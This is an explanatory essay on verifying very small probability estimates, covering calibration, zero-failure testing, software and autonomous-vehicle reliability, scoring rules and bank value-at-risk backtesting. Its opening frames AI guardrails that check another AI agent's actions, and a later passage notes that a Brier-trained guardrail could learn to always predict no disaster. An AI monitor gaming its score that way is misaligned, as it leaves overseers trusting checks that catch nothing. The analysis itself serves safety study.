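# Checking Probability Estimates for Rare, Catastrophic and Unprecedented Events

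## Why a very small probability is hard to check

People who run dangerous systems often have to estimate the probability of a disaster. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor will badly damage its fuel, banks estimate the chance of a ruinous trading day, and physicists have estimated the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Anyone can check everyday forecasts, such as the daily chance of rain, by comparing them with how often it rains. These disasters have happened seldom or never, so analysts rely instead on component tests, accident records, extrapolation from smaller events, simulation, expert judgement and physical argument. How well such evidence can replace a count is an old problem in engineering and finance, and more recently in AI safety.

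The AI version involves a *world model* and a *guardrail*. A world model here is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. A guardrail is a check that blocks a proposed action or output when its predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two. Its "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals, would check the actions of a second AI. For each action, it would identify the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability was too high.

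Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the control software of a power grid. The world model estimates the probability of a catastrophic blackout at one in a million, which is below the threshold of one in 100,000, so the action goes through. That decision was right only if the estimate was roughly correct, and there is no table of past outcomes to check it against.

### Calibration

Probability forecasts are usually judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are calibrated, about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. *Safe Probability* (2016) gives a similar formal definition, in which forecasts are calibrated if the actual probability of the event is *p* across all the cases where the forecast is *p*.

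To test for calibration, one sorts the forecasts by stated probability and counts what happened. Here is an invented record of ten years of daily forecasts, 3,650 in all:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events expected if the forecasts are right | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 204 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 146 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 11 |
| One in a million | 750 | 0.00075 | 0 |

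The forecaster looks well calibrated in the upper rows. The bottom row has no events, as expected if the forecasts are right, but it would probably also have none if they were badly wrong. The chance of seeing no event in 750 trials would be about 93% if the true probability were one in 10,000, and about 47% if it were one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the stated figure. That row would need millions of trials to be informative.

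Good estimates in the upper rows do not show that an estimate in the bottom row is good. Someone can be very good at telling 10% from 50% and have no idea whether a given catastrophe has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the two judgements require different knowledge. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If one action in a million leads to disaster, a program that labels every action "safe" is right 999,999 times out of a million but misses every disaster. A milder version of this problem already occurs in practice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails whose world models are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Where most recorded actions were harmless, a model could keep a fairly high accuracy while missing a substantial share of the risky ones, even though these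 were rule violations common enough to count. Predictions were also worse for events further ahead.

Even when there are plenty of events to count, calibration is a weak requirement. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) calls it only a necessary condition, because "nonsense" predictors almost unrelated to the data can pass the tests. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but useless. A world model that gave every action the average probability of harm would also be calibrated, and a guardrail built on it would block every action or none.

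*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes a harsher objection. It argues that calibration scores count yes-or-no events, whereas most businesses need to account for the size of the loss, and a few losses can be enormous. With such payoffs, "being calibrated in probability is meaningless". This goes too far for a guardrail that checks for one well-defined catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, but it applies fully if "harm" covers both a deleted file and a collapsed power grid.

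### What there is to count

The bottom row is emptier for some events than for others. Here, a *rare event* has a very low probability per trial or per year but has happened at least a few times somewhere. An *unprecedented event* is of a kind that nobody has ever observed. For rare events, the number of trials so far also matters a great deal, so there are three situations to distinguish.

Large daily trading losses are rare, but their predicted frequency can be checked over many trading days. A bank may state a loss that its portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. With about 250 trading days in a year, it should see two or three such losses a year, and after a few years the bank or its regulator can compare the stated frequency with the observed one. Weather forecasts are also easy to check because there are so many to compare with measurements. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex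 Models* (National Research Council, 2012) reports that in Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast, compared with 14°F for forecasting that tomorrow's high will equal today's. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call such tasks "weather-like". Checking becomes harder as the probability falls, because a loss expected on one trading day in 10,000 would occur only about once in forty years.

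Many trials can also help with events that are each very rare, provided there are many different ones. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky described the Good-Turing formula. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations whose kind appeared exactly once. Orlitsky and his students applied the formula to terrorist attacks in some 12,000 cities, and the predictions for cities with few or no attacks matched the later counts well. He did not think any such method could give the probability of nuclear war next year, which is a single event without a large set of similar events to learn from.

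The world's power reactors have had only a handful of severe accidents, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. An analyst can add up the accidents predicted for all reactors over all their years of operation and compare the total with the number that occurred. This comparison may expose an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it is unlikely to reveal an error of a factor of two. It also combines reactors of different designs, ages and operators, so a good match for the whole fleet does not show that the estimate for any one plant is right.

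Estimates based on thin records can also change sharply when a little more data is added. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*, a post by Brinley Codd and Gimber, two Bank of England staff, gives an example. Terrorists carried out 109 deadly attacks on American soil over the 31 years that ended in August 2001, and the 95th percentile, the toll that only the worst 5% of attacks exceeded, was 3 deaths. Extending the record by one month, to include the attacks of 11 September, raises it to 13. Neither figure is any use as a guide to the death toll that day.

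Nobody can compare an estimate for an unprecedented event, such as the worst outcome of a new technology, with an actual outcome. They can compare it only with related evidence, such as the failure rate of a component, a smaller accident of a related kind, or a second calculation by different people. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) states that a model's agreement with observed quantities implies nothing, by itself, about unobserved ones.

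In physical engineering, a model is often built on a theory that nobody doubts, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable components added. There are grounds for trusting its predictions about new conditions if the extrapolation relies on that theory and each weaker component stays within the range where it has been tested. *AI and World Models* suggests that a world model could likewise start from known physics. That would help predict whether a bridge will fall down. It is much less clear what theory could serve the same purpose in predictions about hackers, markets or governments, and many of the harms that worry the designers of guardrails depend on what people do.

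### Where the error comes from

When outcomes are not enough to check an estimate, it helps to know how the estimate might be wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three sources of error in its guidance on reactor risk calculations, and the distinction also works well outside nuclear power.

*Badly measured inputs* are the most familiar kind of error. For example, the calculation needs the failure rate of a pump, but data are scarce because pumps seldom fail. A *wrong model structure* means that the analyst has misunderstood how the parts produce the accident. The calculation might assume that one pump is enough to cool the reactor in some emergency when it takes two. The report uses *model error* for both a wrong model structure and the remaining kind of error, *scenarios left out*. Analysts leave out some scenarios knowingly, such as fires that an earthquake starts,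 because they expect them to add little to the probability. They leave out others because no one has thought of them.

Analysts handle uncertainty about a model's inputs far better than uncertainty about its structure or about unknown failure modes. They can put a probability distribution on each uncertain input and carry it through to the result, and the NRC regards the methods for doing so as fairly mature. When they are unsure about the structure, they typically pick one model and perhaps check how much the answer changes under another. They cannot analyze unknown failure modes at all, so the NRC guards against these with safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring, none of which requires a numerical estimate. Thompson and Smith call an event that a model cannot produce a "Big Surprise". The model gives such an event a probability of zero, however carefully the inputs were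 measured.

Overlooking a scenario distorts a small probability estimate more than a large one, because the missing probability adds to the total. Suppose a calculation omits a route to disaster with a probability of one in 10,000. An estimate of 10% should then have been 10.01%, which hardly matters, but an estimate of one in a million should have been 101 in a million. A mistake in an input usually multiplies the answer instead, so it changes large and small estimates by the same proportion. If a pump fails twice as often as estimated, any accident that requires it to fail is twice as likely, whether the original figure was one in ten or one in a million.

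Structural mistakes can do the same. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if a power cut disables both once in 10,000 demands, they will fail together about 100 times as often, and the power cut will account for nearly all of the risk. Very small probabilities tend to come from multiplying larger ones, so they depend especially heavily on assumptions like independence.

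Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the argument in general form. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report can supply only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What a decision needs is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, then the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top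 ones get.

The other number is much less certain. Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails, and the result depends on that probability. If it is one in a million instead, the overall probability only doubles, to two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that below a certain point the risk depends on the chance of a flaw and how likely the catastrophe is if there is one, rather than on the estimate itself. It does not show that tiny estimates are always far too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which a physicist speaking at a conference put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10<sup>−40</sup>, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

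When an estimate is 40%, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher. When an estimate is below one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only very slightly lower, so doubt about the argument behind the estimate raises it. A second, independent argument for the low estimate brings it back down, because both arguments would have to fail for the risk to be much higher.

Some scientists already adjust their models' probabilities to account for model error. Thompson and Smith cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which judged that the global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the range to which its climate models assigned a 90% probability. This adjustment, based on expert judgement alone, raised the chance of a temperature outside that range from one in ten to about one in three.

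### Validated for what use

*Validation* means gathering evidence that an estimate is close enough to the truth for its intended use. Under the standard engineering definition, which the National Research Council adopts, validation concerns how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Newtonian mechanics, for example, is strictly speaking false but accurate enough for most engineering. For this reason, Oliver and colleagues hold that a model can be valid only for a particular prediction, not in general. The term "validated model" can obscure this because it often sounds like a general approval.

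In that definition, "truth" means the truth about the world. This matters for AI because designers can more easily offer a guarantee about something else. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical safety bound for a predictor of the Scientist AI type. The bound is relative to the probabilities that ideal reasoning would reach from the system's starting assumptions and data. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

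The natural measure of error for a small probability is a ratio, such as a factor of two or an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). How much error is acceptable depends on how far the estimate is from the decision threshold. In the power-grid example, the estimate was one in a million and the threshold was one in 100,000, so the decision would stand even if the estimate were too low by almost a factor of ten. If the estimate were one in 200,000, the decision would be reversed if it were too low by slightly more than a factor of two. An estimate that is too high prevents a useful action, while one that is too low may let a disaster through.

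The more actions a system takes, the lower the threshold for an acceptable probability of disaster per action has to be. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each with a true probability of disaster just under one in 100,000, will cause nearly ten disasters a day on average. To keep the expected number to one every ten years, the average probability per action would have to be below about one in 3.6 billion.

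## How many trials it takes to test a tiny probability

Even a safety test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance that it survives all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is very close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The largest value not rejected satisfies *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, a thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on *p* of about three in 1,000.

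To show that failures happen less than once in a given period, a tester has to observe three such periods without a failure. For example, an AI agent that may cause at most one disaster in ten years would have to run for thirty years without one to show that it meets this limit.

For the critical systems of airliners, the most commonly quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Demonstrating it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous running. The requirement is still reasonable, because Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. That fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in its lifetime,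 about a thirtieth of the hours needed for the demonstration.

### Software that must almost never fail

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means ten billion hours between failures on average. The expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and about 114 years with 10,000.

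Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by extrapolating. They run a program until it fails, repair the fault, run it again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to data from six real programs. They calculated that even if the curves held down to the one-in-a-billion target, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

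The returns diminish because testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault. Testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time, so the count of failure-free hours more or less restarts after each change.

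Redundancy gives a very low estimate of a program's failure rate only if the redundant versions are assumed to fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and a voting mechanism goes with the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour.

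An experiment by Knight and Leveson provides evidence against the assumption of independence. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is likely because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

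An experiment with better software would be less informative, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely record no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would be about 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute a model of joint failures but never confirm one at this level of reliability.

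They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the billion-to-one target takes about 1.3 years. This could help with rarely used software, such as an emergency shutdown system, but only if the tester knows the right answer to every input and the inputs are representative of those that will occur in use.

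Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know in advance which systems will be this reliable, and industrial standards have not solved that problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while another part recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

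### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars have a less demanding target because human drivers kill people fairly often. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

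Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of establishing this at the usual level of significance, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

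Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called this kind of calculation "just silly" on a mailing list, because the fleet need not be limited to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would take 14 years rather than 400 to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator who has let 100,000 cars onto the road has already made that decision on other grounds.

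By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, close to the lowest figure in *Driving to Safety* ten years earlier. For injuries, the results are clear. Through March 2026, Waymo had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same areas would have had about 50. An independent study of some 50 million of its miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Differences this large can be detected without billions of miles of driving.

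Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The 275 million miles would also have to be free of deaths, whoever was at fault. One death would raise the distance needed for the same 95% bound to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

It is also somewhat unclear what the miles measure, because they come from many versions of the software and almost entirely from city streets, while the 2013 death rate covers all roads and vehicle types in the country. The rule of three assumes an unchanging system in unchanging conditions, which Strigini concedes is normally false. He still thinks the calculation is worth doing, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions would also fail under real ones.

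### What earlier evidence can add

Before a car goes on the road, its designers have analysed the brakes, run simulations and reviewed the code. The rule of three ignores this work, but Bayesian inference can take it into account. It begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini model an observer who starts in complete ignorance and then watches a program run for some time without failing. That observer should give even odds that the program will run for as long again, so to expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, they would need to have already watched a billion hours without a failure. An engineer who needs a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to more or less believe, before testing, that the program will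 meet that requirement.

An honest prior for a new system is hard to write down, and small differences in its shape can greatly change the result. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have therefore used *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the target. The method then computes the lowest final confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

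For a record without failures, the worst prior is easy to find. Let *b* be the target rate, *a* the lower rate in the assessor's statement and *c* the assessor's confidence in it. The worst prior puts probability *c* exactly at *a*, the least favourable place the statement allows. It puts the rest just above *b*, where a clean record counts against it least. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the system meets the target are at least

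*c*/(1 − *c*) × *e*<sup>(*b* − *a*)*n*</sup>.

Here is what this gives for cars, with *b* set at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *a* at a tenth of that:

| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
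| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence greatly reduces the test driving needed, but weak prior evidence makes the requirement stricter than the rule of three. The method helps much less with airliners. A manufacturer that starts with 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in ten billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in a rate of one in a billion. Ten thousand hours of testing would improve the odds by about one part in 100,000. Strigini makes the same point about commercial aviation, where flying before certification adds almost nothing to the manufacturer's existing confidence.

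The result therefore depends almost entirely on where the prior confidence comes from, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources. One is a company's record. If its development method has produced *n* ultra-reliable products in *n* attempts, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next still has about an 8% chance of failing, and each earlier product would have needed an enormous operating record to count as a success. Another source is a mathematical proof, which can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly. Bridge builders can add a safety margin against that kind of error, but software has no equivalent because its failures come from odd combinations of events rather than from too much of some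 measurable stress.

Combining these sources helps, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. Conservative Bayesian inference does not change that, but it requires an assessor to state the prior belief openly, so that other people can dispute it.

### Kinds of event nobody has seen

In one case, we can use a record to estimate the chance of unseen events without a prior. The Good-Turing formula, which Orlitsky applied to terrorist attacks, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, using only the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a hospital has recorded 2,000 medication errors, and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next error will be of a new kind is about 2%.

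An observation moved to the end of the record would be new there if and only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of one-off observations therefore measures how often the latest observation is something new.

The formula estimates the total probability of all the unseen kinds, but it does not identify them or measure how harmful they are. It assumes that the next observation will arise in the same way as the earlier ones.

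The formula breaks down for a single event that has no repetitions, because the estimate then depends only on how we label the record. The chance of a nuclear war next year is an example. If we label every year since 1945 "a year without nuclear war", one kind has appeared some 80 times and no kind exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If we count each year as its own kind, on the grounds that no two years are alike, every kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate is 100%.

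### Catching a forecast that is too low

It takes about three million event-free trials to show that a probability is no higher than one in a million. Showing that a forecast is too low can take far fewer trials. Suppose a forecaster says one in a million and the true probability is one in 10,000. The natural measure of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed results are under the true probability than under the forecast.

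Its logarithm grows, on average, by a fixed amount per trial. With *q* as the truth and *p* as the forecast, that amount is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036 nats,

a nat being the unit of natural logarithms. This is also the truth's expected advantage on the *log score*, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so it takes about 8,300 trials on average.

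The figure of 8,300 trials is an average, and results vary widely around it because the evidence comes in jumps. Each uneventful trial counts very slightly in favour of the wrong forecast, while each event multiplies the ratio by 100 in favour of the true probability. There is a 44% chance that 8,300 trials contain no event, which would favour the wrong forecast by about 2.3 to 1. An 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1 requires about 16,100 trials. That is still far fewer than three million, but it depends on the forecast being wrong by a factor of 100. Telling two in a million from one in a million, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about nine million trials.

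Many forecasters instead use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Like the log score, it is a *proper scoring rule*: forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the true probability. But for tiny probabilities, this incentive almost disappears. Stating the true probability lowers the expected penalty by (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, or about one in 100 million per trial, while the difference between the two forecasts' scores varies from trial to trial by about 200 times that amount. A standard test of whether the average difference is above zero, at the 5% level and with 80% power, needs about 250,000 trials.

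Comparing this directly with 16,100 would be unfair to the Brier score, because that figure is for deciding which of two known probabilities fits better, which doesn't require estimating the size of the random variation. The same test on log scores does require that estimate and needs about 100,000 trials, so the Brier score needs about two and a half times as many.

The Brier score's greater weakness is that it barely separates a forecaster who always says zero from one who states the true probability. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the first has an expected penalty of 0.0001 and the second 0.00009999, while always saying 50% would give 0.25. A guardrail trained on the Brier score could therefore learn to predict that disasters never happen with almost no increase in its penalty.

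The log score gives a forecaster who always says zero an infinite penalty, but only when the first event occurs. Until then, the forecaster has a perfect score. Setting a minimum forecast of, say, one in a million limits the penalty to 13.8 nats, but the ranking of forecasters then depends on an arbitrary minimum. Where researchers know the true probabilities, as in some experiments on rare outputs of language models, they can instead score the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

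### How often, and how large

Rainfall, floods and financial losses also have a size, and a forecast can get the frequency right and the size wrong. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a form of calibration for the extremes. It splits the chance that an outcome *Y* exceeds a high threshold *t* by more than *x* into two factors:

*P*(*Y* > *t* + *x*) = *P*(*Y* > *t*) × *P*(*Y* > *t* + *x* | *Y* > *t*).

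Suppose the outcome is daily rainfall and the threshold is 100 mm. The check on the first factor, the *occurrence* of extremes, compares the sum of the forecast probabilities of more than 100 mm with the number of days that had more than 100 mm. The check on the second, their *severity*, uses only those days and finds where each day's excess fell within the forecast distribution of excesses. A value of 0.9 means that the forecast gave a 90% chance of a smaller excess. Over many extreme days, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the forecasts are underestimating how severe the extremes are. Forecasts are tail calibrated if they pass both checks in the limit, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome.

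Neither check is enough alone. A forecast that gives every extreme amount a tenth of its true probability passes the severity check, because the proportions among the extremes are still right. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who predicts the overall frequency of extremes correctly but whose information is unrelated to actual conditions. When a huge outcome occurs, that forecaster was usually expecting a modest one. Ordinary calibration does not always guarantee tail calibration.

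Scoring rules do not help much with this either. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and extend it to sets of scoring rules used together. The extreme tail contains so little probability that an error there can have almost no effect on the expected score.

Nassim Taleb is also concerned with the size of losses when he complains, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, that calibration is meaningless for most businesses. *Probability Calibration under fat-tails* (Salazar, 2020) illustrates this by simulating an insurance policy that pays a fixed sum if a disaster happens. If losses vary only a little around a typical value, a payment of twice that value covers all of them, but no fixed sum is enough if they follow an 80/20 Pareto distribution, in which a fifth of the cases account for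 four fifths of the total.

In that distribution, the average loss above any threshold is about seven times the threshold. A forecaster who knew only the exact chance of losing more than $1 million would not know that such losses average $7 million. The severity check partly answers Taleb, since it tests the sizes of losses. But it needs a fair number of losses above the threshold, so it can't be used for most catastrophes. Daily trading losses are among the better places to try it.

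## Testing daily loss forecasts at banks

Large banks forecast their trading losses every day and find out the next day whether actual losses exceeded the forecast. Regulators count the days when this happens, and a bank with too many has to hold more *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Daily results and a fairly large probability, usually one in 100 per day, make this close to the best case for testing the probability of a rare loss.

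### Two measures of a bad day

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of days.

Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 possible days for its portfolio. The ten worst losses, in millions of dollars, are 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19, 27 and 65, and the next worst is 10. The 99% VaR is $10 million, because losses exceed that amount on 1% of the days. The 99% expected shortfall is the average of those ten losses, which is $20 million.

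If the worst loss were $565 million instead of $65 million, expected shortfall would rise to $70 million but VaR would still be $10 million. A trader who sells insurance against a very unlikely crash can therefore add an enormous potential loss without changing the bank's VaR.

### The traffic-light test

The standard test comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). *Backtesting* means comparing past forecasts with what happened. The committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, was about to let banks calculate their trading capital with their own models, and it wanted a way to check those models.

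Each day, the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR for the positions it holds. If the next day's loss is larger, that day is an *exception*. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, of which a correct model should have 2.5 on average. The count determines the multiplier that converts VaR into required capital, which was at least 3 under the 1996 rules:

- With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and the multiplier stays the same.
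- With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone. The multiplier normally rises by 0.40 for five exceptions and by up to 0.85 for nine, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- With ten or more, it is in the red zone. The multiplier rises by 1, and the supervisor investigates.

The increases in the multiplier are meant to restore the capital that a correct model would have required. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the true 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the reported figure, so the multiplier must rise from 3 to roughly 3.4.

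If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability *q* of one, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>250−*k*</sup>,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This gives the following chances of landing in each zone:

| True daily chance of an exception | Average number in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
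|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, so over ten separate years it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. A model with twice the stated rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in about 44% of years. The committee acknowledged that no single cutoff would keep both kinds of error low, so it created a middle zone where supervisors can use judgement.

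The test is much better at detecting large errors, such as a fivefold one, but smaller errors also matter. If outcomes are normally distributed, a VaR that covers 97% of days instead of 99% is about a fifth too low.

### Too many exceptions, too few, or too close together

The traffic-light test has no penalty for an excessively high VaR, although the bank pays for it by holding more capital. A test that the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995 checks for errors in both directions. For *x* exceptions in *n* days and a stated probability *p*, it calculates

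LR = 2 ln [ (*x*/*n*)<sup>*x*</sup> (1 − *x*/*n*)<sup>*n*−*x*</sup> / ( *p*<sup>*x*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*x*</sup> ) ].

The fraction is the probability of the record at the observed rate of exceptions, divided by its probability at the stated rate. With plenty of data, the test statistic for a correct model exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For a 99% VaR over 250 days, the test rejects a model with no exceptions or with seven or more. It would reject the model with twice the stated rate of exceptions only 24% of the time. Four years of data raise that to about 78%, but a bank usually changes both its portfolio and its model in that time.

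Kupiec's test ignores when the exceptions occur. If a model responds properly to market conditions, an exception today should not make one tomorrow more likely. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks this by estimating two rates: π<sub>0</sub>, the chance of an exception after a day without one, and π<sub>1</sub>, the chance after a day with one. It then calculates

LR = 2 ln [ *L*(π<sub>0</sub>, π<sub>1</sub>) / *L*(π, π) ],

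where *L* is the probability of the observed sequence and π is the overall rate. The threshold is again 3.84. Adding this to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of frequency and timing, with a threshold of 5.99.

A bank with four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, and its Kupiec statistic is only 0.77. But if the four exceptions fell on consecutive days, Christoffersen's statistic is about 23.5, which strongly rejects the model. If they fell on alternate days, the statistic is only 0.13, because the test checks only whether one exception makes another more or less likely the next day. Later tests use the number of days between exceptions to detect looser clusters.

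### Too cautious, then too late

In calm markets, banks' VaR figures have often been too high. In a 2008 paper, Pérignon, Deng and Wang examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, whereas a correct 99% VaR would have produced about 74. They attributed the low count to banks being extremely cautious and underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another. Fee income can also make errors harder to detect, because it adds to recorded profits but is not part of the risk that VaR measures.

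Berkowitz and O'Brien had found a similar pattern in data from six large American banks for 1998 to early 2000. The forecasts were generally conservative, but the exceptions clustered during the market turmoil of autumn 1998, and some losses were far above VaR.

The financial crisis produced many more exceptions. UBS reported 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008, and Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35. In 2008, UBS's losses exceeded its VaR on about one trading day in five, compared with a stated rate of one in 100. Brinley Codd and Gimber recount that in August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is so improbable under a normal distribution that the obvious conclusion is that the model was wrong.

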